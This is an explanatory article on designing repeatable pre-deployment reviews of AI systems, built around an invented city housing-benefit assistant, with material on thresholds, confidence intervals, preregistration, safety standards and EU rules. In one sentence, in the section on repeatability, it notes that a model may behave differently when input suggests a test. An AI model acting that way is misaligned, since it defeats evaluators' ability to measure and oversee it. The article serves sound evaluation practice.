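# Repeatable pre-deployment reviews of AI systems, with pass, fail and stopping criteria

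## What a repeatable review consists of

A pre-deployment review is a check used to decide whether an AI system may be released. The developer may carry it out, or a buyer such as a government office, or an outside evaluator working for either. A review is repeatable when its procedure is written down, so that a second team could follow the same steps and reach the same verdict. Measurement laboratories, telecoms testers and drug researchers have worked this way for decades, but AI evaluators are newer to it. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", although the largest AI developers do have their own release policies.

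### Two reviews of one assistant

In this invented example, a city wants to put an AI assistant on its website to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The assistant is a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) with access to the city's benefit rules. It tells people whether they are likely to qualify, which papers to send and by what date, and what to do when a payment is late. It does not decide claims. The city expects 2,000 questions a month, mostly from tenants, including about 100 from people facing imminent eviction. A wrong answer means a wasted trip or a second form for most users, but it can cause someone facing eviction to miss the last deadline for keeping their home.

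The city could ask a housing-benefit expert to try the assistant for a week. She types in perhaps sixty questions as they occur to her, reads the answers and reports that the assistant seems fine. She may well be right, but if someone disputes her conclusion, the city can't rerun the review, because nobody can tell which questions she asked, what she would have counted as a failure, or whether a bad answer on Friday would have made her continue into the next week. A second expert might also have judged the same answers differently.

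The city could instead have a team write down, before anyone opens the assistant, what it will measure and what result will count as a pass. The team draws 200 questions at random from last year's enquiries to the benefits office, puts them to the assistant, and marks each answer by a written key. It then compares the number of wrong answers with the limit it set and files the verdict with everything needed to check it. This takes longer than the expert's week and may involve less insight per question, but other people can examine the result.

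The written review starts with a criterion, which states what the team measures, on which inputs, against which threshold and with what confidence. For the invented assistant, a criterion might require that fewer than 5% of answers to typical enquiries contain a wrong amount, date or entitlement, at 95% confidence. The team cannot derive the 5% threshold from statistics. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's guide to judging products by measurement, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), leaves the choice of limits to business or policy, because that choice depends on what happens when a product misses them. In the four-step procedure for testing AI products in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), stakeholders agree on numerical limits before testers draw a sample, compute a confidence interval and calculate an index of whether the product is acceptable.

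The next component is the protocol, which fixes how the team will run, grade and analyse the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, sets out what belongs in it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): which test items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. The network also recommends a demanding form of preregistration, in which evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and draft the reports of results before they start setting up the model.

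All this should be fixed in advance because developers have an incentive to report good results. In *PREP-Eval*, a six-phase procedure for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues point out that a developer who chooses afterwards can report only the tests that went well, or pick the measure that makes the system look best. They compare this with medicine, where drug makers' interest in good results led them to hide side effects, and where most jurisdictions now require researchers to register trial plans beforehand. PREP-Eval lets evaluators change the plan when something unexpected happens, as long as the final report lists and explains each deviation.

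A person, a program or another model grades each answer. If the grader is a model, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check its grades against human judgements on a representative sample. A stopping rule, also written before testing, defines when the team has enough evidence. The simplest is to stop after a fixed number of questions, such as 200. The team then uses a decision rule to reach a result. OIML describes a conformity test as measuring, comparing the measurement with the requirement and deciding what to do. It defines a decision rule as a documented statement of how measurement uncertainty will count towards accepting or rejecting the item.

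The last part of a review is the record of how it was done. ETSI's *Glossary*, from the European telecoms standards body, sets a useful minimum for a telecoms test log: it must contain enough for someone to verify that the verdict follows from the results. For a language model, that means keeping the full inputs and outputs and the grader's own logs, and recording the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Evaluators often fall short of this. Carro and colleagues cite an examination of 24 published benchmarks, of which 17 came without easy-to-run scripts for replicating the original results. Trade secret protection may also make an evaluation hard to replicate, according to *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

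### Three meanings of "stopping"

A review needs different stopping rules for when the team knows the answer, when it has stopped finding anything new, and when it has seen something dangerous.

Ending a test once the answer is known is like ending a best-of-seven play-off once one side has won four games, since the remaining games could not change the winner. The organisers set that rule before the first game. If they decided after each game whether to play another, they could keep going until their favourite was ahead. A review team can bias its result in the same way if it watches the results come in and stops when it likes them.

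Red teaming, an open-ended search for inputs that make a system behave badly, ends the way proofreading does. A proofreader who finds thirty misprints on the first reading, four on the second and none on the third sends the book to the printer, though a few misprints may remain. Reviewers can't set a target number of finds, because nobody knows how many there are to begin with. Running out of new finds is therefore weaker evidence than a completed count.

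A halt rule can end a test, hold a release or withdraw a system already in use as soon as a specified event occurs. For the benefits assistant, that event might be a single answer that shows one resident another resident's file. The rule applies even when the results so far point to a comfortable pass, and it requires no estimate of how often the event happens. The term "stopping rule" is best kept for rules that decide whether a test or search has produced enough evidence.

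### Failure rates and the errors in measuring them

An assistant's failure rate depends on both the assistant and the questions it receives. Suppose the invented assistant gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong, but 20% of questions from people facing eviction, whose cases involve court dates and exceptions. In a normal month, that makes 19 wrong answers among 1,900 ordinary questions and 20 among the 100 urgent ones, or just under 2% overall. If rents jump and the urgent questions double to 200 while the total stays the same, the overall rate rises to 2.9% without any change to the assistant. The overall rate also hides the high error rate on urgent questions, which matters most. If the expert's sixty questions followed the normal mix, about three would concern imminent eviction, and the chance that she would see no wrong answers at all is about three in ten.

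Her luck is an example of sampling error, the difference between the rate in a sample and the true rate that arises because a sample is only part of the whole. If the true failure rate is 2% and many teams each test 100 randomly drawn questions without making any mistakes, about 13% of the teams will see no failures and about 5% will see five or more.

The importance of sampling error depends on what the team wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty about the wider population is larger because the choice of questions adds to it, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed set but not across the wider population. The city needs the estimate for the wider population because it cares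 about questions residents have not yet asked.

Statisticians express the uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate. The confidence level describes the method that produces the range: at 95%, if teams repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It does not promise that any particular interval is one of the good ones. Here are three possible results for the invented assistant, each from 200 questions, with a threshold of 5%:

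| Wrong answers | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% | Pass |
| 8 | 4% | 1.7% to 7.7% | Inconclusive |
| 20 | 10% | 6.2% to 15.0% | Fail |

The observed rate of 4% in the middle row is below 5%, but it doesn't justify a pass because an assistant with a true rate of 6% would give eight or fewer wrong answers about 15% of the time. A false pass means passing a system whose true failure rate is unacceptable, and a false fail means failing one whose true rate is acceptable. OIML calls the probabilities of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, respectively, after the people who usually bear the consequences. It warns that when a measured value lies very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50%.

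With a fixed number of questions, a team can reduce the risk of passing a bad system only by increasing the risk of failing a good one, and vice versa. A rule that passes the assistant if fewer than ten of 200 answers are wrong would pass a system with a 6% error rate about 23% of the time and fail one with a 4% error rate about 28% of the time. If the rule allowed at most four wrong answers, the 6% system would pass less than 1% of the time, but the 4% system would fail about 90% of the time. Traffic police face the same trade-off and settle it in the driver's favour. In an example from OIML, with a radar of known accuracy and a limit of 100 km/h, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should write tickets only from 107 km/h. A release review that puts users first would instead require a result well inside the limit.

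A review needs a third verdict for results that support neither a pass nor a fail. ETSI's testers, for example, may return pass, fail or inconclusive. Similarly, when police clock a driver just over the speed limit, they may lack the evidence for a ticket, but that doesn't show the driver was within the limit. If pass and fail were the only verdicts, a team that didn't know the answer would have to report one its evidence didn't support.

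The distinction between a failed and an inconclusive result matters even though a cautious organisation will hold back the system in both cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules for deciding when an AI agent may adopt a new version of itself. Under these rules, both results leave the old version in place, but the log records them separately because they have different implications for later development and for the effort of auditing. A failed assistant needs repair, but after an inconclusive result the team may only need to ask more questions. It may add them only if the plan provided for them, or if the statistical method remains valid when testers look at results as they arrive.

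### Repeatable, reproducible and correct

In measurement, a result is repeatable if the same team gets it again and reproducible if another team does. In chemistry, IUPAC's *repeatability condition of measurement* specifies the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, within a short time. For computing research, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls a result reproducible when an independent group obtains it with the original authors' materials, and replicable when the group builds its own. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) reports that the association swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match other sciences, so older papers may use the terms the other way round. A review that a second team can rerun from the documents is strictly reproducible, though everyday usage also calls it repeatable.

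Even the same team cannot expect identical answers when it repeats a test on a language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs vary even when testers set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero. This can happen, for instance, because of how the provider groups requests for processing. Consistency also varies by task. NIST compared two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%, and found that the models were more consistent across attempts on word problems about small tables than on judging whether arguments were logically valid. A sensible standard for "the same result" is therefore agreement within a stated margin. Measurement scientists call this precision, which JCGM's entry on *measurement precision* defines as closeness of agreement between repeated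 measurements under specified conditions.

Two teams can get similar measurements and still reach opposite verdicts. If they independently test an assistant with a true failure rate of 6%, and both pass it whenever fewer than ten of 200 answers are wrong, they will disagree about 36% of the time, even if both follow the protocol perfectly. If they decide by the confidence interval instead, as in the table, one will pass the assistant and the other fail it well under 1% of the time, and most such tests will be inconclusive. Much of a review's reproducibility therefore comes from allowing an inconclusive verdict.

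A repeatable review can still reach the wrong verdict. If the city's answer key contains last year's income limit, every team that uses it will mark outdated answers as right. Vague definitions do similar harm. Carro and colleagues cite an analysis of four benchmarks for fairness in language software, all of which had severe weaknesses in defining what they measured. A model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, in which case a second team using the same questions will reproduce the first team's error. Rerunning a test reveals errors caused by chance and carelessness, but to find a mistake in the protocol, someone has to check it against the rules, the users and the conditions of actual use.

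## Writing criteria that can be passed or failed

The 5% limit on wrong answers, used as an example for the invented benefits assistant, would be a poor basis for releasing it. At 2,000 questions a month, the assistant could meet that limit and still give nearly 100 wrong answers. The limit also treats an answer that leads to a wasted trip the same as one that leads to someone losing their home. To set a better limit, the team has to decide how much of each kind of harm is acceptable and calculate the limit from that.

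### From a worry to a list of hazards

Councillors in the invented city might worry that the assistant will let people down, but that is too vague to serve as a criterion. The team first writes down the assistant's intended use, which is to explain benefit rules, papers and deadlines to residents on the city's public website, and not to decide claims or advise on court cases. The test centres on questions within that use, but the team can't ignore others, because people facing eviction will ask about their court date whether or not the city meant them to. The EU AI Act's risk-management rules, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, require providers of high-risk systems to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

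The team then lists hazards. Engineers in the process industries do this by taking each thing a plant is supposed to do and asking what would happen if it went wrong in one of a fixed set of ways. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the guide words they use, including "no", "late", "other than", "as well as" and "reverse". When the assistant's job is to tell a resident the deadline for an appeal, "no" would mean an answer that leaves out the deadline, "late" a date after the real one, and "other than" the deadline for a different benefit. "As well as" would mean the right date together with another resident's details. For questions about eligibility, "reverse" would mean telling someone who qualifies that they don't. A second team using the same guide words should produce a similar list. The method finds only hazards that someone on the team can imagine, so the review also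 needs an open-ended search.

Each hazard leads to a requirement with two parts. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* separates what a safety function must do from the probability that it will do so satisfactorily. For example, the assistant must give anyone at risk of eviction the number of the city's emergency housing team. The acceptable failure rate depends on how bad a failure would be.

### Grading severity and likelihood

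Safety engineers often grade a hazard for severity and probability, then read a risk level off a table. The US military's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 standard for the safety of weapons and other equipment, has four severity categories and six probability levels. The percentages below are examples for projects with enough data to use numbers.

| Probability | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
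| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 0.0001% | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Hazard removed | None | None | None | None |

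In US defence projects, the risk level determines how senior an official must accept the risk. A high level does not forbid anyone to use the equipment.

The standard defines severity by deaths, injuries, environmental damage and money, so it has no obvious category for losing a home. The invented city keeps the standard's four severity names but writes its own definitions: a death or serious injury is catastrophic, losing a home is critical, losing a month's benefit is marginal and a wasted trip is negligible. On this scale, a missed emergency is critical and most wrong answers about entitlement are marginal. Disclosing a resident's data can be catastrophic, since the resident may be hiding from a violent former partner.

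The council should write these definitions, because a project team that could redefine "catastrophic" could lower its risk ratings without changing the assistant. The US Air Force (2014) followed a similar rule. Its programme offices could assign numbers to the probability levels to suit their systems, but could not change the severity categories.

A hazard's probability grade can depend on whether the team counts by message or by year. If the assistant misses 0.09% of emergency messages, the hazard is remote when the team counts by message, which makes it a medium risk. But the city receives 1,200 such messages a year, so the chance of at least one miss in a year is about two in three. The hazard is therefore frequent when the team counts by year, and the risk is high. The probability bands are also wide, with "remote" covering everything from one in a thousand down to one in a million.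 A matrix helps the team decide which hazards need the most care, but it doesn't supply a threshold.

Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and plants safe, engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates. For functions needed once a year or less, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the bands limit failures per demand. For functions needed more often, they limit dangerous failures per hour.

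| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The required level depends on how much harm people will tolerate. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers can calculate the permitted failure rate of a rarely used function by dividing the hazard rate (how often the dangerous event may happen) by the demand rate (how often the function is needed). If a valve has to act once every two years and an explosion is tolerable at most once in 10,000 years, the valve may fail on one demand in 5,000, which puts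 it in safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

All the parts of a safety function share one allowance for failure. Under the method in Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, engineers add up the failure rates of the parts, and the total must stay within the limit. If the allowance for missed emergencies is 0.1% and a broken telephone link spoils 0.05% of the replies, the link uses half the allowance, leaving the other half for the language model and all the other parts. The team should therefore test the website as residents will use it, with every link and form in place.

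### Where the threshold comes from

The invented city can use the same division for missed emergencies. Suppose the council decides that the assistant may contribute to at most one lost home in five years, or 0.2 a year. Caseworkers estimate that, of the people whom the assistant fails to direct to urgent help, one in ten will find no help elsewhere and will lose their home. With 1,200 emergency messages a year, the calculation is:

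tolerable failure rate = 0.2 ÷ (1,200 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17%

This method ties the limit to something councillors can argue about. It also shows that the limit has to tighten as use grows, since ten times as many messages would lower it to 0.017%. Its drawbacks are that someone has to say in public how many lost homes are tolerable, and that the inputs may be guesses, like the caseworkers' figure of one in ten.

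A threshold can also come from the performance of the staff or system that the AI replaces. The city could mark a sample of the benefits office's past replies by the same key and require the assistant to do at least as well. Residents would probably find that fair, and nobody would have to put a figure on tolerable harm. However, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that people perform differently, so a developer must decide whether to compare the system with the average performer or the best, and whether it has to outperform them on every measure.

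Their example is an AI tool for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. If the tool replaces yearly check-ups by dermatologists, they would require it to outperform dermatologists, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They add that one might hold an AI system to a higher standard than the existing procedure, for instance because people find its decisions hard to contest. An assistant may also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas a clerk who has misread a rule misleads only the people that clerk deals with.

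For later releases, the easiest rule to apply is "no worse than the previous version". The team can put the same questions to both versions, and users already live with the old one's failures. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a heading for "similarly safe or safer models" in its template for developers' safety policies. The rule can't be applied to a first release, and it accepts any faults the old version had. It can also let quality decline over several releases, because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal and the team has to allow some margin. If the first version gets 2% of answers wrong and the margin is half a percentage point, four successive releases could each pass and bring the rate to 4%. The team can prevent this by comparing every release with one fixed reference version.

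Some teams may adopt a round figure such as 80% correct. A shared convention makes products easy to compare, and a team that adopts it before testing can't adjust it to fit the results. It may be good enough for screening early prototypes. But the figure isn't based on how much harm wrong answers would do. At 80%, the invented assistant could give 400 wrong answers a month.

The city can use more than one method. For answers about entitlement, it starts from its staff's error rate. Suppose a sample of past replies shows that staff get 2% wrong. The council considers that too high for a service that will repeat its mistakes. It would accept 0.5%, or ten wrong answers a month, because the benefits office has enough people to trace and correct that many.

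Further improvement can still be worthwhile after a system meets a threshold. The process in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Management* (2026) includes evaluating whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) before accepting it. If a one-line change would halve the number of missed emergencies, the city should make it even if the rate is already below the limit.

### What European rules ask for

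Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The 2026 amendment, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as evaluating eligibility for public benefits. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the applicable date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

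If the invented city were in the EU, it would be unclear whether its assistant counted as high-risk. *Essential Services*, the European Commission's page of examples, puts systems that assess a person's eligibility for a benefit in the high-risk class, along with a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application. It excludes a tool that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable services and pre-fill their forms. An assistant that tells residents whether they are likely to qualify seems to fall between these examples. The city needs thresholds anyway, so it would do well to write them as if the duty applied.

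The Act leaves providers to set numerical thresholds. Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but gives no measure of acceptability. European standards bodies are working on technical standards for accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect these to deal mostly with procedure, and think no uniform threshold could work across such varied uses.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary EU code of practice. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers these models, not AI systems, so it could apply to the company that supplies the assistant's underlying model but not to the city. Under Commitment 4, signatories specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from such models, and use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the model (text as reproduced in the Future of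 Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*).

Measure 4.1 of the code adds a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the evaluation, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users bypass. The code sets no common figures. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that biological risk evaluations are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

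The invented city needs a margin too, because a confidence level accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for test messages that are clearer than those frightened people write, or for a bad guess by the caseworkers. The city therefore lowers its emergency limit from 0.17% to 0.1%. At that rate, it would stay within one lost home in five years even if one in six of the people the assistant failed to direct lost their home, instead of one in ten.

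### Four criteria for the benefits assistant

The team still has to specify the metric, the inputs, the required confidence and the consequence of missing the threshold. A careless choice of metric can make the earlier work useless. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention an app whose maker claims 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma. They point out that, because melanoma is so rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Emergencies make up 5% of the invented assistant's questions, so a program that never recognised one would still classify 95% of questions correctly. The team must therefore measure missed emergencies as a share of all emergency questions.

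These are the four invented criteria:

| Criterion | What the team measures | Threshold and confidence | If the assistant misses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | Share of messages from people facing eviction to which the reply gives no direction to urgent help | Under 0.1%, at 95% confidence | No release |
| Entitlement | Share of randomly drawn enquiries to which the reply contains a wrong amount, date or entitlement | 0.5% is acceptable and 2% unacceptable, with at most a 5% chance of failing an assistant at 0.5% or passing one at 2% | Repair and a new test |
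| Search | Share of adversarial sessions that reveal a type of failure not seen before | Under 1%, at 95% confidence | No release while the search goes on |
| Disclosure | Whether the assistant has any route to other residents' data, by inspection | No access | No release until the city closes the route |

The emergency criterion depends on two definitions. A message counts as an emergency if the writer has received a notice to leave, or expects a court hearing or a visit from bailiffs within 28 days. A reply counts as a direction to urgent help only if it contains the emergency team's number and tells the resident to call that day, so a link to the general housing page would fail. Showing that the assistant misses only 0.1% of emergencies takes thousands of test messages. Even at that rate it would be a weak safety device, because it would miss 1.2 emergencies a year, about 14 times the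 highest hourly failure rate that SIL 1 allows. The city should therefore also display the emergency number permanently at the top of the page.

The entitlement criterion uses two error rates, 0.5% and 2%, because no test of reasonable size can distinguish an assistant that gets 1.9% of answers wrong from one that gets 2.1% wrong. The city will accept either verdict if the true rate is between 0.5% and 2%, so it wants protection from a wrong verdict only at or outside those limits.

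For the search criterion, a session is an hour in which a tester tries to make the assistant misbehave. The team has to define "type of failure" beforehand, or testers could lower the rate by classifying every new failure as an existing type. The criterion covers only undiscovered failures. The team repairs failures that testers have already found and adds them to its fixed tests.

Testing can't show that disclosure is rare enough. If the city would tolerate one leak in ten years, the limit would be one in 240,000 questions. To support that limit, the team would need about 720,000 test questions without a leak, or thirty years' worth of enquiries. The city instead gives the assistant no access to residents' files. Article 9 likewise requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and *MIL-STD-882E* has an "eliminated" level for measures like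 withholding access.

An inspector then checks that the assistant has no password for the claims database, that its document store contains only published rules, and that nothing one resident types can appear in another's conversation. Without access to the database, the assistant can't look up a resident's own claim. The inspector may overlook something, so the rule to halt the service after a single leaked file still applies.

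### Hazards that nobody can quantify

The arithmetic behind such criteria can look more solid than it is. The 0.17% rests partly on a guess by caseworkers, which someone who sees only the finished criterion won't know. For some hazards, nobody can make even a reasonable guess. We don't know how often a discouraging tone leads an eligible person to give up on a claim, let alone how likely a far more capable model is to help someone start an epidemic. A team that insists on numbers may neglect such hazards in favour of those it can count. Engineers who use IEC 61508 have a similar difficulty with software. They calculate failure rates for hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but they guard against design errors, including software errors, mainly by using stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels.

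A team that doesn't write down a threshold still applies one. An expert who tries an assistant for a week and finds it fine would have objected at some number of bad answers, though she might not be able to say how many. The same is true of AI developers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena argues that a model's safety depends on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but that providers aren't required to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

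Other people can trace a written threshold to its source and correct it, though it may be just as arbitrary as an unwritten one. If the invented city's records later show that three in ten of the people the assistant failed to direct lost their homes, the council knows which figure to change, and the tolerable rate falls from 0.17% to about 0.06%.

This is a good argument for stating thresholds, but it doesn't justify making up probabilities. If nobody can estimate a hazard's rate, the team can write a different kind of criterion, as the city did for disclosure. AI developers often set limits on a model's abilities because testing them is easier than estimating the chance that someone will misuse them. If the team does use an estimated rate, it should round the figure to one digit and record beside the criterion where each input came from and who supplied it.

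## Designing a test that others can rerun and that measures the right thing

Two teams could apply the invented city's entitlement criterion to the same assistant and measure different error rates, for example if one tests the bare language model and the other tests the finished website, or if only one counts a reply that never arrives as an error. The protocol must specify these choices before testing starts. It must also base the test on how residents will use the assistant.

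### What a protocol fixes

The last column holds invented entries for the benefits assistant. Developers measure a model's output in tokens, each of which is a short word or part of a longer one.

| Item | How it can change the result | Entry for the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version and surrounding software | Suppliers update models under the same name, and filters or web forms can alter a reply | Dated model version, supplier and website build, with no updates during the test |
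| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | An order to keep replies short may cost the resident a deadline | The exact text planned for launch |
| Tools | A model that can search documents relies less on memory | Search of the published benefit rules, no internet |
| Sampling settings | They control chance in the wording and how long the model reasons | The launch settings |
| Attempts per item | Keeping the best of several replies raises the score | One reply per question |
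| Time and token budgets | A model that runs out of either fails questions it could have answered | 30 seconds and 1,000 tokens |
| Elicitation effort (work to bring out what a model can do) | A clumsy prompt hides ability | Five days of tuning by two people, on separate questions |
| Test items | Hard questions produce more failures than typical ones | A random draw from last year's enquiries |
| Grading instructions | Graders may disagree about a half-right answer | A written key with worked examples |
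| Exclusions | Leaving out awkward cases lowers the error rate | Blank messages, and timeouts for the entitlement criterion only |
| Analysis | The same replies can yield several different rates | Wrong replies as a share of all replies received |
| Deviations | Unplanned changes can favour one verdict | A dated log, with results before and after each change |

OpenAI reported two different scores for GPT-5.4 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gave a score of 62.6 out of 100. Seven weeks later, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave 55.7. OpenAI had updated its implementation of the test, and GPT-5.4's answers averaged 2,275 characters instead of 3,311. Longer answers have more chances to cover the points that graders look for. By running several models at different verbosity settings, OpenAI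 estimated that 500 extra characters add about three points, so the shorter answers would account for roughly six of the seven points GPT-5.4 lost. When OpenAI corrected for length, GPT-5.1 fell from first of five models to last.

Comparisons between models can also shift. In March, OpenAI reported that 100% of GPT-5.4's replies to requests about non-violent wrongdoing were acceptable, against 92.3% of GPT-5.2's, a statistically significant improvement. In April's results, GPT-5.2 scored 99.3% in the same category, so the improvement had almost disappeared. OpenAI says such shifts can occur because it tests the latest version of each older model and because results vary somewhat. To tell which of these happened, a second team needs the exact versions of both the model and the test.

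In the analysis, the team also has to specify the unit it counts. In conversations where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per reply. The invented city counts replies because one wrong date can spoil an otherwise correct answer.

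The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose the assistant answers a certain kind of question correctly nine times out of ten, independently each time, and the team asks each question three times. The assistant succeeds on 99.9% of the questions if one right answer is enough, 97.2% if most of the answers must be right, and 72.9% if all three must be. Evaluators call the first measure pass@3. It makes sense for a programmer who can run three drafts and keep the one that works, but a resident gets one reply and can't tell whether it is right.

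Whether a system passes can depend on which replies the test excludes. If four of 800 replies are wrong and another 12 never arrive because the supplier's server is too slow, the error rate is about 0.5% without the missing replies and 2% when they count as errors. The city called 0.5% acceptable and 2% unacceptable. In the entitlement test, it excludes timeouts because a resident who gets no answer can phone the office, but it reports how many occurred. In the emergency test, it counts them as misses because a resident who gets no answer isn't directed to urgent help.

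### Registering the plan

Preregistration means filing a dated protocol with someone outside the team before collecting any results. In the strict form that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, evaluators file the protocol before they set up the model. But the team needs the model to try out its prompts and answer key.

Splitting the test items avoids this difficulty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests two to five items for free exploration, a tuning set for adjusting prompts and settings, and an evaluation set that nobody looks at until tuning is over. It lists tuning and reporting on the same items among the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning, but says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages.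 A release review, however, needs most of its items for the verdict, so the invented city divides its pool of 2,000 past enquiries into five for exploration, 395 for tuning and 1,600 sealed for evaluation.

The city then registers its plan in two steps. Before the supplier grants access, the team files the criteria, the sampling method, the analysis and a time limit for tuning. When the tuning ends, it files the final prompt, settings and answer key, and only then opens the sealed questions. With each filing, it gives the council's auditor a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. This lets the team keep the questions secret and still prove later that it didn't swap them.

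Even a planned test usually produces some unexpected results. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on avoiding hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing hateful content, and its policies allow such translation. It left the score in place and explained it in a note, so readers can judge the explanation. A team that investigates only disappointing scores will miss the errors that made the system look better, so the plan should require the same inspection of a random sample of successes.

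All this takes time. It is worthwhile once someone will use the result to decide whether to release the system, but probably not for an early prototype.

### What official guidance covers

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It recommends scoring every model in the same way, but allows evaluators to vary prompts and settings to measure each model's best performance. It also recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs, and comparing early results with published scores because a provider may be serving a model in a degraded form. The document doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, red teaming, AI agents (systems that act through tools) or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Which practices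 an evaluator with little money should put first is still an open question. The invented city has to write its own questions and reach a verdict, so this guidance helps it only with running the test.

In January 2026, NIST issued a draft guide to choosing and running automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, and to analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such evaluations can't meet every objective. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to the draft, recommends that NIST also address evaluation for certification and the needs of readers without technical training. Both gaps matter to a council that has to act on a test report. In November, NIST opened a further draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence". Uplift is how much better people perform a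 task with AI than with, say, an internet search. The network left out this subject too.

NIST is also preparing a proposal for an international standard on AI testing. NIST's *Outline* (2025) defines testing as determining measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. It distinguishes verification (checking a system against its specification) from validation (checking that the system suits its intended use). If the invented assistant stated every appeal rule correctly but in language that tenants couldn't follow, it might pass verification and fail validation. The standard will not prescribe methods because NIST considers the field too unsettled. At the end of July 2026, NIST still had only a draft outline of the standard.

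In August, NIST followed with a more practical draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out four stages for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights sees this as an attempt to avoid a familiar problem, in which organisations become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

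### Questions unlike those of real users

OpenAI piloted a test of GPT-5.4 Thinking based on real traffic. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model write its own version of the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.05% of them broke its harassment policy. On a separate set of prompts OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, the figure was 21%, some 450 times as high. Difficult prompts expose weaknesses with few questions, but they don't measure how often users will meet those weaknesses.

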